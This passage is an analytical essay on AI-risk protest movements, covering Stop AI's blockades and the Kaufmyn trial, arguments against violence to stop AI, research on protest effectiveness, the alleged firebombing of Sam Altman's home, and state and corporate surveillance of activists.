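Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. The two governments have since at least agreed to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China confirmed that there would be a dialogue on AI.

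The talks show that both governments see some shared danger. They are weak evidence that either would accept a limit, since governments often set up such channels to manage a rivalry they intend to continue. Trump said in the same month that he would not put brakes on the industry. Still, the incident channel resembles an early step in MIRI's gradual plan. If either government gave advance notice of even one large training run and let the other's inspectors check it, that would be much better evidence that a verified limit is possible.

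## Breaking the law to stop AI: the arguments and the evidence

Some supporters of a ban are unwilling to wait for Washington and Beijing to agree on a limit, which may never happen. On 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, as Pho reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026). A hunger strike is usually legal, but blocking a company's doors is a crime, and one protester has served a jail sentence for it. In April someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. That is also a crime, but the arguments about firebombing have little in common with those about blocking doors.

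### What makes lawbreaking civil disobedience

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. The protesters act openly and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the legal system as a whole. A saboteur normally works in secret and hopes to avoid being caught. Civil disobedience also tries to win over the majority, whereas someone who threatens or attacks people wants to frighten them into giving way.

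Rawls thought civil disobedience was justified in a reasonably just democracy if it opposed a clear and serious injustice and normal appeals to the majority had failed. He also thought that groups with equally good grounds should not all break the law at once, because respect for the law might collapse. Martin Luther King set similar conditions in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963), which he wrote after his arrest for marching against segregation in defiance of a court order. He said campaigners should establish the facts, try to negotiate and prepare to take blows without hitting back before they take direct action. He wrote that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty".

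### Stop AI's blockades at OpenAI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 to demand a permanent worldwide ban on the kind of AI that they think would kill everyone. Stop AI says it blocked OpenAI's entrance twice and the road outside once that autumn. On 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. When they refused, police cited them and cut the chain.

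| Condition | How the February blockade compares |
|---|---|
| Public | The protesters gave their reasons and stayed until the police came |
| Nonviolent | They attacked nobody, though the district attorney said they had endangered public safety |
| Accepting the penalty | Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, said she was willing to go to jail, and did |
| Limited disorder | A small group blocked one building |
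| Clear and serious injustice | Disputed, because the harm is a forecast |
| Other means exhausted | Doubtful in early 2025 |

Rawls had good reason to ask for a clear injustice. Anyone could read a segregation law and see that it treated people unequally, but he thought complaints about economic policy were usually too uncertain to justify breaking the law. The danger from AI is similarly uncertain. Kaufmyn's best answer was to quote Altman, who has said that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". If a company admits that it may be endangering everyone without having asked them, its conduct could be unjust even if the risk is small.

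It is harder to argue that the protesters had tried everything else. When the blockades began in September 2024, hardly any legislator had considered a ban on superintelligence. Later that month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for the largest models, but the legislature had passed it, so ordinary politics was not hopeless. Rawls did allow that some cases are so extreme that people need not try lawful means first. Someone who expects superintelligence within a year or two could claim that exception, but would have to persuade people who don't share that expectation.

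### The necessity defence and the verdict

Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty and relied on the defence of necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California, defendants must prove that they acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative and did not create a greater danger than the one they prevented. They must also have believed, reasonably, that the act was necessary.

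Blockades rarely meet these conditions. Even if the jury accepted that superintelligence could kill everyone, the chain could not have prevented it, and the police had offered the protesters a lawful place to protest. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled out the defence for protesters who break a law they don't object to, such as trespass, to change a policy. The court reasoned that they can always lobby Congress instead. The ruling does not bind California state courts, but its reasoning fits this case closely.

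Kaufmyn's lawyer tried to make Altman testify. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that a member of the defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* adds that the court later cancelled it. Stuart Russell did testify for her. In June 2026 the jury rejected her defence and convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

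The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to her lawyer, the judge had also dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns. If so, the court punished her for trespassing and refusing to leave, not for interfering with OpenAI's business.

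She began her sentence on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* calls her the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. She is more likely the first to serve a sentence for one, because police had booked Reichstadter into the county jail the previous December for allegedly ignoring a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* reported that David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a non-profit that warns about AI, said she might become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". But Parks broke the rule she opposed, and about 40,000 Black residents of Montgomery then boycotted the buses for more than a year. By comparison, around 20 people came to Stop AI's press conference after the sentencing.

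The blockades have continued on a small scale. In August 2026, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before being removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested and cited four Stop AI members for blocking the company's entrance (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). By then Congress had bills to consider and campaigners had sued the companies. The protesters could say they had tried lawful means, though it was too early to say that those means had failed.

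### PauseAI's rule against breaking the law

PauseAI, a larger group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, forbids civil disobedience. It counts property damage as violence and bars volunteers from trespassing, barricading gates or chaining themselves to doors, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted in *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*. Kirchner and Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI. They wanted to break the law, but Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organization PauseAI US, did not. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

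PauseAI's rule is stricter than Rawls or King would require, and it probably gets the group less publicity, but volunteers and the public can easily see what it forbids. A group that breaks some laws has to keep persuading its members not to go further, and Stop AI struggled to do this. In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared, and OpenAI told employees to stay inside after callers told the police that he had threatened to kill people at its offices. Other members found his flat empty and warned the police and several AI companies.

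Those members acted responsibly, and Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent. But King's movement held workshops in which volunteers practised staying calm while being insulted and hit, and it asked them to decide beforehand whether they could. A loosely organized group that expects the world to end soon especially needs such discipline.

### Whether belief in extinction implies violence

Some critics argue that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would use violence to stop it. Even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would outweigh almost any crime in a simple calculation of expected lives. Some conclude that people who warn of extinction but stay peaceful cannot mean what they say, while others conclude that the belief is too dangerous to spread. A few forum writers who take the danger seriously find it inconsistent that their own side will not discuss violence.

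None of this affects whether the danger is real. Yudkowsky points out in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a claim does not become false because someone might use it to justify violence. In 1945 many people feared that the spread of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war. They worked on treaties, and nobody expected them to prove their sincerity by attacking the owners of uranium mines.

His main reply to the argument for violence is that it would not work, because other companies and researchers would carry on. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would fail however desperate the parent was. One reader objected that this misses how an attacker thinks. Altman does contribute to AI development, so a closer comparison would be a parent who attacks smokers. This comparison makes the mistake clearer, because the attacker is right that his target is part of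 the cause but wrong to think that removing the target would end the danger.

Violence also costs a movement the public trust it needs to get a law passed. A calculation with invented numbers shows why higher stakes do not change the answer. Suppose a law would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points and has a 5% chance of passing. An attack that lowered that chance to 4% would raise the risk by

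10 × (0.05 − 0.04) = 0.1 percentage points.

Suppose also that a year's delay in frontier research cuts the risk by one point, and that the attack delays it by a day because other companies continue. The benefit is then 1 ÷ 365, or about 0.003 points, and the harm is more than thirty times as large. The number of lives at stake multiplies the benefit and the harm equally, so it does not change this ratio.

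Yudkowsky also points to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Some of them taunt campaigners for not being violent, and he infers that they expect to benefit from an attack. This is weak evidence, because people also taunt opponents just to make them look insincere.

Neither reply would convince someone who was sure that his own attack would work. But no private person has the authority to decide this for everyone else. Officials who enforce a ban act under published rules, and courts and voters can correct them. A lone attacker decides a disputed scientific question on his own and punishes people who have broken no law. Self-defence is as weak a justification for him as for a state that bombs a data centre, because training a model is not an imminent attack.

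Private judgement is also unreliable when many people exercise it separately. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016). If any member of a group can act alone, the member who most overestimates the benefits is the likeliest to act. Suppose 1,000 frightened people each have a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that violence is justified. The chance that at least one of them does so is

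1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A rule that rejects private violence whatever anyone's calculation says is therefore much safer than asking each person to calculate carefully.

The same arithmetic supports the view that warnings of extinction are dangerous in themselves. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. She may well be right that this sometimes happens, but any warning of a great danger could have the same effect, including a true one. Yudkowsky argues that no society should let the most unstable listener decide what others may discuss.

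Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, says nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". People who spread the warning can reduce the danger Weiss-Blatt describes by condemning violence plainly and giving their followers lawful work.

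### If the law refuses to act

After fasting for 30 days outside Anthropic in 2025, Reichstadter wrote that the AI industry was flourishing under the protection of "corrupt and inept governments", according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Some forum writers ask what opponents of AI should do if the industry's money defeats every serious bill.

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people may resist a ruler who abuses his power when no judge on earth can hear their complaint. Americans who want a ban can still go to court and vote. Congress did not pass the Sanders-Casar bill in 2026, but that did not leave the bill's supporters without a vote. Lobbying can make the result less fair, but voters still approved nearly all the local limits on data centres that November.

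The objection is stronger for people in other countries, who would share the danger but have no vote in Congress. Their exclusion gives them a claim to be heard, but a stranger who attacked a laboratory on their behalf would be making the decision without them, just as he accuses the company of doing.

Governments may never act. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, nonviolent campaigning would then have failed and everyone would die. Violence would not prevent this either. A government that refused to restrain AI because it considered the technology a military priority would defend its laboratories. As one forum writer observed, private opponents would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which is much harder than winning a vote. Opponents could still use civil disobedience, and researchers could refuse to do the work.

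### Research on mass campaigns and terrorism

Yudkowsky writes that statistics favour nonviolent movements, especially in states with functioning police. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it fully achieved its stated goal soon after its peak. By this measure, 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is mainly because nonviolent campaigns are larger. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent one, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at a crowd that may include their relatives.

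Critics object to how they sorted the cases. The nonviolent group includes Iran's revolution of 1977–79 and the first Palestinian intifada, both of which involved a good deal of rioting or stone-throwing. Alexei Anisin (2020) added campaigns he thought they had missed, separated strictly nonviolent movements from those that used unarmed violence, and found that the latter did at least as well. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that riots in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 were associated with political liberalization. People may also choose violence mainly where peaceful protest has little hope, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

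These are serious objections to the claim that only strict nonviolence works. But they offer little support for an attack by one person or a small cell, because the riots in these studies usually accompanied mass movements. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that both methods had become less successful, with fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and about 8% of violent ones succeeding since 2010.

"Why Terrorism Does Not Work" (Max Abrahms, 2006) examined 28 organizations that the US government had listed as terrorist and identified 42 policy aims among them. The organizations had achieved three of these aims, or 7%, and all three successes came from groups that mostly attacked military targets. Abrahms argues that when a group attacks civilians, people assume it wants to destroy their society and so see no point in concessions. The list is not a random sample, since a group that achieved its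 aims early might never have been added. Other researchers have found that in African civil wars, governments were more likely to negotiate with rebels who used more terrorism. But those rebels had armies, and a government at war has reasons to negotiate that it would not have with a lone arsonist.

Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay offered counterexamples. The American revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks both took power by force, and some former members of the Weather Underground, which bombed government buildings in the 1970s, later had good university careers. The two revolutions involved armies and governments that were losing control, which is why Yudkowsky's condition about functioning police matters. The university careers show that the bombers could regain social acceptance, but not that the bombs advanced their cause.

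### How voters react to disruption and violence

Omar Wasow's "Agenda Seeding" (2020) examines Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5% in presidential elections. Press coverage turned to civil rights when protests were nonviolent, particularly if police or white mobs attacked the marchers, but to crime and disorder when protesters started the violence. To isolate the effect of the riots that followed King's murder in April 1968, Wasow used rainfall that month, because rain keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that the riots moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

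The best evidence on the other side comes from the 1992 Los Angeles riots, in which more than 60 people died. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared local votes on school spending before and after the riots and found a liberal shift. Both Black and white voters had become more politically active. The riots followed the acquittal of police officers after a video of them beating Rodney King had been broadcast nationwide, and many people who condemned the violence already understood the grievance. Far fewer people would understand the grievance behind an attack on an AI laboratory.

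Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested milder tactics in "The Activist's Dilemma" (2020). In six experiments, people read about protests by various movements, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion. Participants supported a movement less if its members blocked a road or damaged property, because they thought these actions were immoral and identified less with the protesters. Padlocking a door, as Stop AI did, would probably have a similar effect.

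A movement's extreme wing can still help its moderates. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people and found that a group using radical tactics made a moderate group in the same movement more popular. The moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison, although its description had not changed. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found signs of the same effect in a real protest. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organization, though the change was small.

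This radical flank effect can also harm a movement. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied nonviolent campaigns that had an armed group fighting alongside them. The armed group made no clear difference to success overall, but campaigns with one tended to attract fewer participants, and Chenoweth thinks nonviolence works because of participation.

Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues (2025) reviewed dozens of recent studies of climate activism. They found fairly strong evidence that it can shift opinion and press coverage, but much less evidence that it reduces emissions. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed the wider literature on protest, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones do not, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Another reader replied that researchers and journals may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence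 works. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on protests against AI.

### What carries over to a small movement that wants a treaty

We can infer very little about AI campaigners' chances from Chenoweth and Stephan's success rates, because crowds as small as the campaigners' can't stop an economy or make soldiers change sides. In the original data, no campaign failed once 3.5% of the population had taken part at its peak, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. A lawful rally outside Anthropic on 19 November drew just over 100, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that hundreds marched through London the same month in a protest organized by PauseAI's British branch.

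The research on public opinion is more relevant, since a small movement also depends on how voters and journalists see it. Wasow's findings may apply even more strongly to AI, because many people know so little about the movement that they could come to associate it mainly with one violent act. The benefit that Simpson and colleagues found depends on people being able to tell moderates from radicals. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and campaign on almost the same issue, and after the April attack Elmore had to explain to reporters that her group had nothing to do with it. PauseAI's strict rule would help the public tell the two groups apart only if people had heard of the rule.

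Hardly any of these studies address the added difficulty of securing a treaty. Campaigners for a worldwide ban need the Chinese government to agree, while civil rights marchers only needed Congress to act, and a blockade in San Francisco puts no pressure on Beijing. The nuclear freeze movement is a closer precedent. About a million people rallied for a freeze in Central Park in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. Historians still disagree about how much the movement contributed to the 1987 missile treaty, since Gorbachev's rise to power also made an agreement more likely.

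The landmine campaign shows that a movement can get a treaty without huge crowds. Six organizations began it in 1992, using research, lobbying and the testimony of survivors, and 122 countries signed a ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not. Landmine campaigners could still save many lives without them, but a ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would leave the leading developers free to continue.

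## How states respond when a movement's supporters commit crimes

When a supporter of a cause commits a serious crime, the police have to arrest that person and find out whether anyone helped. Governments have often gone further and treated the wider movement as part of the threat. Campaigners for limits on AI had reason to fear this after the attack on Sam Altman's home on 10 April 2026.

### The attack and the charges

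At about 3:37 a.m. someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, there. Nobody was hurt. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore that Moreno-Gama appeared to be the man on video at both places, and that police found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document on him.

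Villalobos writes that in the document, titled "Your Last Warning", Moreno-Gama said he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman and that anyone who advocated killing had to "lead by example". The document also listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, and a later part was about "our impending extinction". These are allegations, and the affidavit had to show only probable cause for an arrest, which is far less than a jury needs to convict.

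| Court | Charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| California | Attempted murder, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats | 19 years to life |
| Federal | Attempting to damage or destroy property with fire or explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal | Possessing an unregistered firearm | Up to 10 years |

The "firearm" in the federal charge is the incendiary device, because the statute counts such devices as firearms. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) described it as a gun. Police later recovered an actual gun from a hotel room registered to Moreno-Gama, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

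He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). She had earlier called the case a property crime at best and accused prosecutors of seeking Altman's favour. El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) reported that the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the attack was targeted and that she would bring the same charges whoever the victim was. Prosecutors say he tried to kill both Altman and a security guard at the house.

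Attempted murder requires intent to kill, so a jury could decide that Moreno-Gama threw the device and still acquit him of that charge. The document would be strong evidence of intent if he wrote it and meant it. The defence can point out that the device hit a gate, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis.

On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but Ward said she was not seeking it at that stage. No verdict had emerged in either case by early December.

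### His contact with campaigners

FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that Moreno-Gama had been active on a PauseAI forum on Discord, a chat service, two years before the attack, and that it was unclear what had led him from online discussion to violence. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack. Ward says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. None of this suggests that a campaign group helped Moreno-Gama or knew what he was planning.

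The police have looked for an accomplice. Maxwell reported in June that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy, but following it up is ordinary detective work because it concerns one crime and one possible helper.

Police also investigated reported gunfire near Altman's house two days after the firebombing, but nobody has publicly established a political motive for it. On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed". According to the *Wall Street Journal* report carried by The Currency, he said he needed to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence. The evidence is far too weak to count these episodes as a wave of anti-AI attacks.

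### What the word "terrorism" adds

The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said in his office's press release, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), that the office would treat the firebombing as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Several news reports left out this condition, including one by FOX 11 and Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026), so readers could easily have thought that prosecutors had already concluded the attack was domestic terrorism.

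Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate crime, so the label matters mostly for investigations and sentencing. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, judges can start from a much longer recommended sentence if certain crimes, including arson, were calculated to influence the government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it. Someone who committed one of these crimes to frighten Congress into banning AI would meet that test, but someone who wanted only to kill the head of a private company would not clearly meet it.

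The label can also change how officials treat people who have committed no violence. Officials who see an attack as an isolated crime look for the attacker's accomplices, but if they see it as the product of an extremist movement, they may start looking for other members, which requires deciding who counts as a member.

### From arsonists to advocacy groups

Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, people burned down buildings in the United States in the names of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front, including several at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado. In 2005 John Lewis, a senior FBI official, told a Senate committee that the eco-terrorism and animal-rights movement was the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. The arsonists had done extensive damage but had not killed anyone, whereas a right-wing extremist had killed 168 people in Oklahoma City ten years earlier.

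The FBI's main investigation, Operation Backfire, relied on a former member of one cell who agreed to record his friends. In 2007 a federal judge in Oregon sentenced ten people to prison terms of about three to thirteen years, and applied the terrorism guideline to some of them. The defendants had pleaded guilty to serious crimes, so their convictions don't show that the government was punishing environmentalists for their opinions.

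The case of Eric McDavid is more troubling. An FBI informant known as "Anna" joined his small group, supplied money and a cabin, and encouraged a plan to bomb targets in California. The group never carried it out, but a court sentenced McDavid to almost 20 years in prison. He claimed that Anna had drawn him in by encouraging his romantic interest in her. He was freed in 2015, after nine years, because the government had failed to give his lawyers letters that supported this claim. Infiltrators can prevent attacks, but those who give a group too much support or encouragement may help create the plots they report.

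The FBI also investigated people connected with Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. *A Review of the FBI's Investigations of Certain Domestic Advocacy Groups*, published by the Justice Department's inspector general in 2010, did not find that agents had chosen these groups because of their views, but it found that some investigations had weak grounds and others had gone on too long. In some cases the FBI had classified nonviolent civil disobedience under "acts of terrorism", which could put a protester on a watch list. A group like Stop AI, which blocks doors, could be misclassified in the same way.

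### Prosecuting the organizers

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) wanted to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. Its campaigners also pressured the company's banks, insurers and customers. SHAC's American website published the names and home addresses of employees and reported what activists had done to them, including smashing windows and threatening families.

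In 2006 a jury in New Jersey convicted SHAC's American organization and six of its organizers, mostly of conspiracy, and a judge later sent the six to prison for one to six years. The government didn't have to prove they had smashed the windows themselves. In *United States v. Fullmer* (2009), an appeals court upheld the convictions by two votes to one. The court said the First Amendment protected general praise for illegal protest, but not instructions that coordinated attacks on companies' computers at a set time. It also held that some of the defendants' conduct amounted to true threats, meaning serious expressions of an intent to harm someone.

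AI campaigners can learn from the SHAC defendants, who would have been much safer if they had criticized the company without publishing employees' addresses or reports celebrating attacks on them. But prosecutors can also bring conspiracy charges against people on the edge of an illegal campaign, and jurors may struggle to separate what one defendant wrote from what a stranger did after reading it.

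Congress then passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006, which strengthened a 1992 law by covering threats against people and damage to businesses that deal with an animal enterprise, such as a laboratory's bank. The Act exempts peaceful picketing and other protected speech, and losses from a lawful boycott don't count as economic damage. Even so, the Act's title applies the word "terrorism" to some crimes that injure nobody. In 2010, in one of the first prosecutions under the Act, a judge dismissed the charges against four protesters because the indictment did not explain what each had done.

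Prosecutors can also pressure the people who fund a movement. In 2023 police in Atlanta arrested three organizers of a bail fund that supported protesters against a police training centre, some of whom had committed arson. Georgia later charged 61 people with racketeering. Prosecutors dropped the money-laundering charges against the fund's organizers in 2024. In 2025, after the defendants had faced charges for about two years, a judge dismissed the racketeering case, ruling that the state attorney general had lacked the authority to bring it.

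### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Britain's home secretary can ban an organization as terrorist if Parliament approves, a power that the United States lacks. Palestine Action damaged the property of arms companies that it linked to Israel. In June 2025 its members broke into a Royal Air Force base and sprayed paint into the engines of two aircraft. A ban on the group took effect on 5 July.

The Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism to include serious damage to property, and serious disruption of an electronic system, if the aim is to influence the government for a political cause. Once the government has banned a group, joining it, inviting support for it or raising money for it carries up to 14 years in prison. Displaying a sign that suggests support carries up to six months. After the government banned Palestine Action, police arrested more than 2,000 people, most of them for quietly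 holding placards that said they supported the group.

In February 2026 the High Court ruled in favour of Huda Ammori, a co-founder of Palestine Action. The judges accepted that the group promoted its cause through crime and that a small number of its actions amounted to terrorism. But they held that the home secretary had not followed her own policy on when to ban a group, and that the ban interfered disproportionately with freedom of expression and assembly. Prosecutors could still use ordinary criminal law against anyone who broke into a base. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

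A British group that chained the doors of an AI company would be unlikely to meet the definition of terrorism, but one that destroyed the chips in a data centre might. If the government banned that group, a retired teacher could commit a crime by holding a sign that supported it, even if she knew nothing about the raid. Yudkowsky describes lawful force as predictable and avoidable. The ban fits that description because the teacher can avoid arrest by putting down the sign, but she then has to stop expressing a political opinion in public.

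### What American authorities have done about anti-technology extremism

In September 2025 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 on domestic terrorism and political violence. It directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate networks behind political violence, the Treasury to trace their money, and the tax authorities to make sure no tax-exempt group is financing them. It also lists beliefs it describes as common among people who commit such violence, including "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". The list doesn't include opposition to AI, although an official could stretch "anti-capitalism" to cover a campaign against large technology companies.

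*WIRED* linked this memorandum to more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. The magazine's introduction, reproduced in Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows*, describes the memorandum as an instruction to target anyone with certain views. The memorandum's text is narrower, since it ties those views to violent conduct, but it is reasonable to fear that officials might apply it the way *WIRED* describes.

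According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, the reports use the term "anti-technology extremists". Their subjects range from the Zizians, a small group linked to several killings, to town hall meetings. One New York report forecast that disruption from AI in the next five years could lead to large protests that "devolve into civil unrest", according to Tom's Hardware. A city can legitimately use such a forecast to prepare ambulances, but it is a poor reason to keep files on people who attend the meetings.

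Some of this work began before anyone attacked Altman's house. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre in Philadelphia, warned other agencies in a bulletin that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. The bulletin listed possible attackers ranging from white supremacists to anarchists. The Intercept (2026) obtained it and reported that staff had based it partly on hostile internet comments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the city's police had monitored social media posts criticizing data centres.

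A calculation with invented numbers shows why angry comments are a bad way to find attackers. Suppose 100,000 people post hostile remarks about AI, five of them will commit violence, and a screening method catches 80% of the violent and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag

0.8 × 5 + 0.01 × 99,995 ≈ 1,004 people,

and only four of them will be dangerous. Police who interviewed all 1,004 would spend most of their time frightening people who had broken no law.

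Federal rules already set a better standard. Under Part 23 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, criminal intelligence systems that run on certain federal grants may keep information about a person only if that person is reasonably suspected of involvement in crime. They may record the person's political views only if the information relates directly to that crime. General threat bulletins that name nobody can fall outside this rule, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials are following it.

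### Whether Anthropic monitors activists

In September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Common Dreams spread the story in *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's questions.

Anthropic's own job advertisements partly confirm this. In *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, the company seeks someone to "identify, assess, and track global threats", including terrorism, crime and activism. Boguslaw quotes similar words from a different advertisement. Neither quotation names a campaign group or makes clear whether "activism" means a blockade, a lawful march or someone's opinions.

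Boguslaw's other main evidence is a 2025 podcast interview with two Anthropic security managers, which shows that the company was already watching for protests before the April attack. One of them said that Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about unfolding events, had reported that organizers had moved a planned protest to an earlier time. The warning came about an hour ahead, and an Anthropic executive took another route to a hotel. The quoted passage does not establish that the protest had anything to do with AI. It also describes avoiding a crowd, which is very different from keeping files on the people in it.

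Anthropic told *The Wall Street Journal* that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and it has reported threats to police. In one case, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". He later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. Anthropic reportedly refused to show police the messages, citing its own policy. This protected some of the man's privacy but left the police with little to judge him by.

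The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic monitors activism as a possible security threat, but "pre-crime" is Boguslaw's description, and he does not show that the company keeps records on peaceful campaigners in general. The concern is still fair, because the same category covers everyone from a stalker to a parent with a leaflet. A legal expert quoted by Common Dreams warned that AI companies will face more pressure to over-report to the police as they become more unpopular. Anthropic could address much of this concern by publishing what makes someone a person of interest, how long it keeps the records and when it shares them.

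Boguslaw also worries about proposals to designate AI as "critical infrastructure", like water and electricity. He says this would give AI companies more access to government intelligence and more influence over whom officials regard as a threat. One supporter he cites, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safety rules, so support for the designation can come from wanting AI systems better protected. Any such law would need to exclude protest from its definition of a threat.

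### Whether warnings of extinction incite violence

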